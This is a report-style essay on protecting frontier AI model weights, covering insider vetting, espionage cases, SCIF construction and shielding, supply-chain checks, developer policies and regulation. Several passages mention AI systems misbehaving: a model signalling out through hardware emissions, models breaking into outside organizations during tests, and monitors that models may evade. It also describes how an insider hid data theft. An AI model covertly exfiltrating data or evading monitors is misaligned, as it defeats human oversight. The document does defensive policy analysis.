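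### Researchers who are not US citizens

Many of the people who build leading AI models come from other countries, but companies don't publish how many. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at US AI companies were not US citizens, perhaps including some in critical positions whom the companies could not replace. She guessed that about 70 percent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian. She called her numbers informal, and the xAI figure describes people's origins rather than their citizenship.

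The think tank MacroPolo counted the researchers who wrote top papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures don't measure citizenship, but they suggest a citizens-only rule would exclude a large share of the best researchers.

Thiergart argues that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry, and that strict limits on who may know what would hurt research productivity too much. She says China has a larger talent pool, so the United States should welcome anyone who wants to be on its side and can pass a new kind of check. A researcher who can't get approval in the US may also take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

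The case for stricter vetting is that a developer could spend years on secure chips and buildings and still lose its weights to an employee it never checked. A foreign agency will prefer that route if it is the cheapest. ClearanceJobs describes vetted staff as a central line of defense for secure AI projects, in which cleared engineers would be the gatekeepers.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by vetting people according to their access. Few researchers need custody of the weights, and the rest can use interfaces that don't expose the files. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, has staff from all over the world, but only a limited number must hold clearances, according to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory keeps no classified material on site. Vetting only the custodians does little to protect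 algorithmic insights, which hundreds of researchers may need to know.

### Discrimination by nationality

Excluding everyone from a particular country is a poor way to keep out spies. Suppose 400 of a company's researchers come from one country and two of them work for its intelligence service (invented figures). Excluding the whole group removes the two spies and 398 honest researchers, and the intelligence service can still bribe someone from another country.

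Hiring only citizens may also be illegal. US law prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and it protects permanent residents and refugees from most citizens-only hiring rules. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizenship, but a company can't create one by adopting its own clearance scheme. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out equivalent screening standards for non-citizens and foreign offices.

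A government can put pressure on an employee by threatening relatives who live abroad. A developer should therefore ask every employee in a sensitive job about foreign contacts, whatever passport they hold, and judge the individual circumstances. It also needs a safe way for employees to report threats. An employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to hide it, which gives the foreign agency even more control over them. Nevo proposes clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies when they are threatened.

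### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Thiergart, who mentions the case without naming Ding, puts the total at more than 500 documents. Meanwhile, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work.

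In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Screening before he was hired would probably not have caught him, since the thefts began three years later. To get a US clearance, he would have had to answer questions about his foreign ties, but automated checks of US police and credit records would not have revealed a job in Beijing. The SL5 draft limits second jobs and requires notice of travel, so under its rules he would have had to disclose what he was doing or lie about it. A program that compared his badge records with the location of his logins could have exposed the false attendance.

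Monitoring the laptop had the best chance of stopping the theft early. Software that blocks or reports uploads to personal cloud accounts could have caught the first files in 2022. Ding first copied text into notes, which may have helped him avoid detection, so the software would have had to examine everything that left the laptop, not just the original files. Two-person approval for access to the weights would have made no difference, because he took technical documents.

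### The OpenAI recording device

On October 9, 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Officials say he wanted to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026).

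Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the prosecutors' account and notes that the defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. The engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025. Before the device appeared, he allegedly used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Around September 30, staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, about two days after someone had installed it. Security cameras had recorded him on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On October 5, he allegedly returned and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device. According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive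 meeting room*, OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him.

If the allegations are true, physical security caught him. A badge lock that admitted only authorized people might have kept him out of the room, and a company can install one in weeks. Staff running an insider threat program might have noticed the questions about executive meeting rooms, but only if someone was checking the tool's logs for them. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that a background check in 2025 would have found a problem.

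CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that the accused engineer is a Saudi citizen. A policy that singled out Chinese researchers would not have applied to him, while a locked door and regular searches of the room would have worked against an employee of any nationality.

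## Classified-grade facilities and trusted supply chains

In many offices the walls stop at a suspended ceiling, so an intruder can get around a locked door by lifting a tile and climbing over the wall. The US government keeps its most closely held secrets in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are rooms or buildings built to a standard that covers such gaps. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number of secure areas of all kinds in the US private sector at over ten thousand.

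### What a SCIF has to withstand

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) turn it into instructions for builders. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous shell. A typical wall has three layers of plasterboard and sound-absorbing filling to keep people outside from overhearing conversations. If classified material is stored in the open and no other guarded area surrounds the room, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood to slow down anyone who tries to cut through.

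Every opening weakens the shell, so air ducts larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or grilles. Pipes and cables that serve other rooms need special approval to pass through. There is only one main entrance, and the specification recommends a vestibule behind it to block the view inside and muffle sound.

Alarms cover the doors and the space inside. Guards have 15 minutes to respond if staff lock the secrets in approved safes when they leave ("closed storage"). If the secrets stay out ("open storage"), guards have 5 minutes, or 15 if the room is inside another protected area, such as a fenced compound. A data center resembles open storage because its drives stay in the racks day and night. A thief who needs 10 minutes to remove a drive and leave would still be there if guards arrived within 5 minutes, but could be gone if they took 15.

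Staff leave their phones outside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) because a phone can record, photograph and transmit. Cables that carry unencrypted secrets out of the SCIF run through a hardened or alarmed pipe, which makes them difficult to tap.

### Shielding against leaked signals

Computers give off faint radio waves, and their power use changes slightly with the data they process. An eavesdropper with good equipment can sometimes reconstruct the data from either. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the defenses against it. Metal foil or sheeting around the whole room blocks the radio waves, and filters on the power lines hide the changes in current. A government specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and decides how much shielding and filtering it needs.

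Leaked signals probably endanger encryption keys more than weights, because keys are much shorter. An eavesdropper who could read a megabit per second, which is a generous assumption, would need years to collect the weights but less than a thousandth of a second to collect a 256-bit key. Ordinary data centers have little protection against such leaks. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls against them outside classified settings.

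### The SL5 draft's version

Thiergart and colleagues adapt the SCIF rules to AI companies. They would require every system with a network path to the protected models to be in a "Red Zone" that meets the applicable parts of ICD 705. Those parts depend on whether the developer wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights. Soundproof walls, for example, protect researchers' conversations more than they protect files.

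The draft is stricter than the SCIF rules in some ways. Every entrance and exit needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Staff have to remove or disable the wireless parts of all equipment. Even encrypted traffic from a weight enclave needs protected cabling whenever it leaves the Red Zone.

The racks that hold the weights also need their own shielding, in case the building's shielding has a gap. The rack shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power. Because power in open air falls with the square of the distance, a receiver that could pick up an unshielded rack from a kilometer away would have to be about a centimeter from a shielded one. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions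 to send messages out. They leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

A government official approves a real SCIF. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would give the approval. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the approver works for the company that wants the building open.

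Outside inspectors find problems even at companies with long experience of classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees contractors on 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to GAO. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations, ExecutiveGov reports. Nearly 60 percent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system. A developer could pay an independent firm to inspect its site, but the firm would know less than the government about how foreign agencies break into secure facilities.

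### How long a SCIF takes

SCIFs typically take 12 to 18 months to accredit, according to the trade magazine Area Development, which warned that rising demand could push this to 24 to 36 months. Demand is rising because the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all SCIFs in the United States meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. AI developers aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029 will therefore compete with defense contractors for the same builders and consultants. Fisher puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space and notes that some components take a long time to arrive.

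Part of the delay comes from having to do the steps in order. A government official has to approve a security plan before the owner awards the construction contract, then approve the final design before work starts. When the room is finished, specialists test the shielding. DAVIS Construction (2025), a builder, advises owners to allow time for repairs in case the shielding fails. According to a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), classified networks can be installed only after accreditation, although an interim approval may let some equipment in earlier.

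A bill, H.R. 6326, would have the Pentagon plan how to run some of these steps in parallel and use standard building designs (summarized in Congress Docket's *To accelerate accreditation and access to sensitive compartmented information facilities for industry*). A developer that certifies its own site can already do both.

### From a room to a data center

These times are for facilities that are mostly offices, conference rooms and laboratories. They are a poor guide to how long a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts would take, mainly because of heat. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which has to leave through the shell. Removing 300 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 7 tonnes of water per second. Every pipe that crosses the shielding could let signals leak out, and the power filters have to handle the full 300 megawatts.

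Air can pass through shielding via a honeycomb of deep, narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves too long to fit. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the draft's range, the waves are 3 centimeters long, so each tube has to be less than about 1.5 centimeters wide. This works well for an office, but cooling thousands of racks this way is a much larger engineering job.

Testing the shielding on every rack would be slow because a large site has so many. A 300-megawatt site would have 2,000 racks if each drew 150 kilowatts, a figure chosen for illustration. One crew testing a rack per day would need more than five years, and ten crews would need about 200 days. Technicians would also open the racks constantly to replace failed parts, and a badly closed door lets signals out.

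Converting an existing site avoids some of the construction. The SCIF specification accepts existing brick or concrete walls if they are solid enough. But *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center*, by Armag, a maker of secure modular buildings, says that even a small prefabricated data center needs extensive changes to its structure, soundproofing, radio shielding and security systems. Some products are advertised as ready-made SCIFs, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that such claims may not be accurate.

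An old building may also be too small. The Department of Energy's *Interim Classified Data Center Project* (2025) plans new standalone facilities because existing data centers lack the power, cooling and space for expected growth.

### What a working site can add

The times in this table are rough estimates for a site that the developer controls.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | Time to add |
|---|---|---|
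| Ban on phones and other personal devices | Recording and hidden transmitters | Days to weeks |
| More guards, and searches at the exits | Carrying out drives, bringing in devices | 1 to 3 months |
| Locked racks with alarms | A technician or visitor removing a drive | 1 to 3 months |
| Alarms with a 5-minute response | Break-ins | 2 to 6 months |
| Entry vestibules | Following someone through a door | 3 to 9 months |
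| Protected cabling | Wiretaps | 3 to 12 months |
| Shielded racks | Leaked radio signals | 1 to 2 years, if the site can cool them |
| Shielded shell and filtered power for a whole building | Leaked signals, eavesdropping | 2 years or more, usually in a new building |

The first three measures need little more than staff and ordinary equipment. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes at least five people. Searches are worth starting early, because an egress limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

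The shell, the shielding and the points where power and water enter belong in the original design, because adding them later means emptying the hall and stopping work. A developer planning a new site should decide on them before it orders the cooling system, even if it isn't sure it will need SL5.

The SCIF rules include a quicker option for meetings. The government can approve an ordinary room as a temporary secure working area for up to 12 months, with no special construction, if people use it for secret work less than 40 hours a month and store nothing there. A developer could copy this approach for discussions of algorithmic insights, but not for protecting weights, because weights have to be stored.

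### Checking suppliers and parts

An attacker who can't get into the building may be able to tamper with a server before it arrives. The simplest defense, which a developer can start immediately, is to list every direct supplier, what it provides, which systems use its products and how much damage a compromised part could do. The list takes weeks to compile and shows which deliveries deserve the most attention.

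Inspection can start at the same time. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests of critical parts before first use and periodically afterward. Inspectors can compare the X-rays with those of a trusted part. This should reveal an extra circuit board between a processor and its memory, but a change inside the chip is much harder to see.

Testing a sample works well against widespread tampering but badly against a targeted attack. Suppose a developer inspects 300 of 10,000 chips at random, and inspection always detects tampering. The developer has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if an attacker has altered 1 percent of them, but only a 3 percent chance if the attacker has altered just one. The developer can make a targeted attack harder by choosing at random which servers will hold keys or weights, so that the attacker doesn't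 know which machine to alter. It can also inspect every machine that holds keys, since there are few of them.

Contracts take longer to change. The draft calls for suppliers to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, and for developers to examine companies several steps up the supply chain. A developer can add such terms when it next signs a contract, but the supplier may refuse them. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little bargaining power because so few companies make the main AI components.

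Replacing a supplier can take years. A developer can find another source of cables or cabinets in months, but moving to a different AI chip means rewriting software and waiting for deliveries. Where there is no real alternative, Thiergart and colleagues accept extra checks in place of a new supplier.

Through its Trusted Foundry program, the US government has access to chip factories it has vetted. Private companies can use the program only for government contracts, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to help with some components at most. Building new factories takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A factory in the US can still be compromised if a foreign intelligence agency recruits someone who works there.

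### Nevo's national program

In 2025, Nevo proposed that the US government lead a two- to three-year program on SL5. He argued that companies would not pay for it because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. He also thought a highly secure AI data center was unlikely to be built without government support.

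The facilities part of the program has three stages:

- A feasibility study would examine which government and commercial sites could be converted, what a new one would need, and which legal powers and operating model it would require.
- Small pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. They would test the security technology and train staff.
- Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

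Nevo wants the Commerce Department to track components from the factory to the data center, including along shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. The government could then publish lists of trusted suppliers, invest in domestic production and keep a reserve of critical parts, like the country's oil reserve. It could also share some of its technology for preventing tampering and signal leaks, which it has been reluctant to release.

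Nevo gives no schedule for the separate stages, and two to three years looks too short for all of them. If the study took 6 months and the pilot 18, a three-year program would leave one year to build a data center. Finishing only the pilot in two to three years is much more plausible.

Government ownership has advantages over a private site, including access to secret intelligence and an accrediting official who doesn't work for the developer. But it would give the government physical control over the machines that run a company's most valuable models, which the developer may not want. Nevo would leave open whether government agencies or the companies deploy the tools.

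### What the US government has done

The government has moved toward parts of this plan, mostly through recommendations and drafts. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). A year later, NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson covered only the computing environment. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a government standard on AI data center security.

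President Trump took the most concrete step on June 5, 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for the government's own access to computing power, which should include AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". It also gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These may cover the physical security of data centers, help with vetting staff, and joint research that companies can't do alone.

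Those deadlines passed on September 3 and October 3, 2026. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap, and the new facilities depend on funding from Congress. The facilities are also meant for national security agencies, so a developer can't assume it could keep its own unreleased models there. In their 2026 memo, Rosen and Covino still recommended a small pilot for running models, to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs.

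### A small site for a finished model

Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to be critical to protect. This is the most practical part of his plan, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The weights of a 10-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 35 NVIDIA B300 chips, so a site with 20 racks of 72 chips could run several dozen copies. At the earlier figure of 150 kilowatts per rack, it would draw about 3 megawatts, or 1 percent of the 300-megawatt site's power. Shielding and testing 20 racks would take weeks.

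A developer could build such a site without waiting for the government. If work started in December 2026 and took 18 months, the site would be ready in June 2028. If demand for builders doubled that time to 36 months, the site would be ready in December 2029, at the end of the SL5 Task Force's target period. Until a model needs protection, the site could run less sensitive work. Nevo suggests work for government clients, which would also give the staff practice.

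The site could serve the developer's own researchers but not millions of customers, and it would be too small for the largest training runs. If a model needed much more training, the developer would have to move it back to the main cluster or delay the training.

Moving a model to a more secure facility can't undo an earlier theft. The weights sit on the training cluster for months before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be, so the cluster still needs limits on access and outgoing data. After the move, the developer has to destroy the checkpoints and backups left behind. It should decide before training starts which test results would trigger a move, since debating this after training would leave the finished weights on ordinary servers for longer.

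## Why some available measures are not in place

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defenses in April 2026, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless a rule allows it as a result. This change needs no new chips, buildings or clearances, so the company could have made it well before then. Long lead times don't explain why developers adopt such quick measures late, although they do explain why nobody has a shielded data center full of tamper-proof chips.

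### How secure developers are now

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. This was her impression, since companies don't publish their security levels, and it is more than 18 months old.

Later assessments are only slightly higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at broadly SL3. The *Financial Times* story about RAND's reviews, which Anthropic disputes, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. None of these estimates is based on a published audit, so they may agree partly because a small field of experts shares the same impressions.

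A single security level also hides differences between measures. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which the essay counts as an SL4 measure. But it enforces its egress limits in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that no leading developer, itself included, could reliably stop states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security. It also noted that blocking distillation and misuse makes stealing the weights more attractive.

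### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
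| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably about SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and have AI analyze it | Probably about SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, that policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now says it can't commit unilaterally to the measures in the right-hand column.

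In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in the last row, based on what it expected from future models. By its own recommendation, leading developers should now have security of about SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets a target date of July 1, 2027 for its main hardening goal, which calls for a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list. The recommendation may also be too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants to keep even teams backed by top-tier states from obtaining stolen weights, but RAND designed SL4 to stop states' standard operations, not their highest-priority ones.

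OpenAI's policy distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. Of the 12 companies METR compared, only eight state conditions for halting development.

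These promises are hard to compare. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various security standards and used different thresholds for tightening protection.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer's most dangerous model may be one it never releases. Companies keep versions without safety training to use in tests, and versions they have trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. OpenAI also offers vetted cyber defenders variants of its models that are better at hacking or refuse fewer security-related requests.

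OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers internal use, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes as unusual among company policies. But the rule misses models that nobody evaluates because the company never plans to release them, and models that are riskier than the public version but below the Critical level.

Anthropic covers some internal models in its risk reports, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A published risk analysis gives outsiders useful information, but it doesn't commit the company to a particular level of security.

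The essay proposes that companies list their internal models, screen them automatically for risk, and protect the riskier ones well enough to stop OC4 attackers. Internal models are a practical place to start because they can run with much lower egress limits and fewer users.

### Companies bear only part of the harm

Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. This can make a security measure not worth its cost to the company even when it is worthwhile for society. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $100 million measure would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points (all invented figures). On average, the measure would save the developer $40 million, which is less than it costs, but would save society as a whole $440 million.

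Mitch and colleagues found the same problem in other industries. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and the sites' owners would bear only part of the harm from an attack. The government therefore required the owners to take precautions.

If this were the main reason for weak security, developers would protect themselves well against thieves who hurt their business and less well against other thieves. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard roughly fits this pattern, since it covers criminals and corporate spies but not states that target the company. But states are also the hardest attackers to stop, which could explain the pattern instead.

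Some exclusions also reflect a developer's judgment about how dangerous a threat is. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that the protections were active. It argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using an unrestricted model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, than through theft. It also said that only relatively few employees might be able to steal the model.

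The argument is reasonable for a model whose main danger is misuse by amateurs, but a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. It also does not address the advantage a state could gain by secretly using a stolen model for its own research.

### Fear of falling behind

Anthropic said it changed its policy because of competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

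The policy therefore makes some commitments conditional on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them or do better, and delay until it can.
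- If one competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell which of these conditions applies, because developers keep many details of their security secret. An independent auditor who could confirm a company's security level without publishing its weak points would make such commitments more useful.

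The argument also benefits companies that want to keep developing models, so it should be checked against what they do. Anthropic's 2026 hardening effort is the best public evidence. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

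If those engineers spent three months on the effort, it took 37.5 person-years. At $1 million per person-year (an invented figure), that comes to $37.5 million, not counting the researchers' time or revenue lost to delayed features. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, about 10,000 times as much.

Anthropic says it started the effort because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of AI agents had outgrown its access controls, and its infrastructure was expanding quickly. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Most such measures had been feasible earlier, and Anthropic still had competitors, so the change seems to have been in how urgent its leaders thought the work was. This is only one company's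 account, but it suggests that low priority can delay quick measures more than competition does. Permanent restrictions are a harder test of this, because they continue to burden the company after the engineers return to their old jobs.

### How much strict security slows research

Thiergart warns that strict limits on who may know what would hurt productivity too much. This is plausible, because people would hear about fewer results from other teams and wait longer for approvals, but nobody has published a good measurement of the loss.

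In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of its main work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company first set a May deadline for an inventory of what it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, then moved the deadline to September because it wanted the same resources for the broader hardening effort. Early discussions had also left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

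By October, it had built prototypes and was running work in them to test how much productivity would be lost. It had identified the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped operation, but had put little effort into the physical controls. It had also begun using some of the controls routinely and planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

Anthropic hasn't published a figure for how much strict security controls slow its research. Its plans suggest that isolation is easier for running a finished model than for research. A developer could estimate the slowdown by giving the same tasks to two similar groups of researchers, with only one group under strict controls, and then publish the difference in completion time.

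### A shortage of security staff

There is less evidence that a shortage of security staff is holding developers back. Anthropic's reassignments show that ordinary engineers can do part of the work, such as removing old accounts and rebuilding tools. But it also had to postpone its study of isolated networks to speed up simpler improvements, which suggests that, despite having plenty of money, it had too few people who could do both.

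People with experience of state attackers are still hard to hire, and employees also have to accept stricter security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how new measures would affect their work before designing them. Their answers should help a developer find the restrictions that people would try to get around, though researchers shouldn't get a veto.

### Safety research also needs access

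Cutting access may also make models less safe by hindering safety research. Much of this research consists of testing the strongest available model, retraining it slightly and seeing how its behavior changes. Researchers working on AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to, need to test their monitoring on models capable of evading it. If only a few trusted people can work with those models, fewer people will find the problems. Long waits for approval could especially harm exploratory work, where researchers choose each experiment based on the last result.

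Better interfaces allow much of this work to continue. Anthropic's page about planned ASL-3 safeguards (2026) reproduces an October 2024 plan to give researchers user-friendly tools "without direct access to model weights". Many tests only require sending text and reading the answer, which is how Anthropic's outside bug hunters look for jailbreaks. In 2026, Anthropic compared their results with those of an automated testing system on eight questions and three versions of the company's safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases.

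Interpretability research is harder to do through restricted interfaces, so a developer can give the small group who do it an isolated room and let other safety researchers use reviewed tools. These restrictions hinder safety research mainly where the tools don't exist yet or can't give researchers the information they need.

Weak security can interrupt safety research too. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones, after its models broke into outside organizations during tests. It resumed them with stricter isolation and live monitoring. Better isolation from the start would probably have prevented the interruption.

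### What other industries' rules achieved

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US compliance regimes, systems that require companies in an industry to adopt security measures and include checks that they do. The regimes covered chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records, payment cards and defense contractors. They concluded that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, checks and penalties. Common rules can also reduce companies' fear of falling behind competitors, if they trust that those competitors have to follow the same rules.

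It can take decades for an industry's standards to become enforceable, as it did for electricity. A 1965 blackout cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry then adopted voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after an even larger blackout in 2003.

Rules also weaken without enough inspectors. The staff investigating breaches of health-data rules shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 people at one point, while incidents and complaints rose. The payment card industry relied partly on automated scans, some of which missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The government's authority to enforce the chemical-plant rules expired in 2023.

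Mitch and colleagues proposed four approaches for AI and rated each one. The times in the last column are rough estimates based on what each approach would require.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies | Estimated time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards under a new federal law | High | High | High | 2 to 5 years |
| Conditions for selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
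| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low | 1 to 2 years |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low | Months |

The ratings are judgments, since the study found too little public data to determine which existing regimes had produced the best security. They still suggest a difficult choice, because the approach most likely to secure models against states would probably be ready too late for the models that developers are training now.

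### Legal duties in 2026

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights, including those of models that never leave the company, from theft by insiders and outsiders. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. A developer that publishes an ambitious plan and fails to follow it risks a penalty, which could encourage vague promises.

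The law also does not require developers to report every theft of weights as a critical safety incident. A theft counts only if it results in death or injury, which may happen long afterward or never become known. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that includes any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights. That definition is better because other developers may need to respond to the same attackers before anyone gets hurt.

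The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. METR notes that they must also define levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This encourages them to plan protections early, but the act's word "adequate" leaves room for dispute about how much protection a state-level threat requires.

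### Faster forms of pressure

Large customers can act sooner than legislators. A government agency or bank could require independent security tests the next time it signs a contract with an AI developer. The US military already uses a contract clause to make suppliers protect sensitive defense information. Such terms could speed up adoption of the quicker measures within months, but they affect only developers that want the customer's business, and a customer may care more about its own data than about the model weights.

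Insurers could also make policy renewal conditional on measures such as two-person approval. But they would mainly cover the developer's losses, not the wider harm from a stolen model, so their requirements might be much weaker than society needs. They also have few known thefts on which to base premiums.

Governments could lower the cost of better security instead of penalizing developers that lack it. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers and giving developers access to government staff vetting programs and teams that simulate attacks. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. A developer planning a new data center would then have a reason to include strong security in the original design.

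## A hardening plan for short notice, in order

Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but the automated AI research they want to protect could arrive first. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is months before the target date for its main hardening goal.

A developer in this position needs a short-notice plan, an ordered set of measures chosen for what they can achieve before a near deadline.

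### How near the deadline is

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The underlying figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

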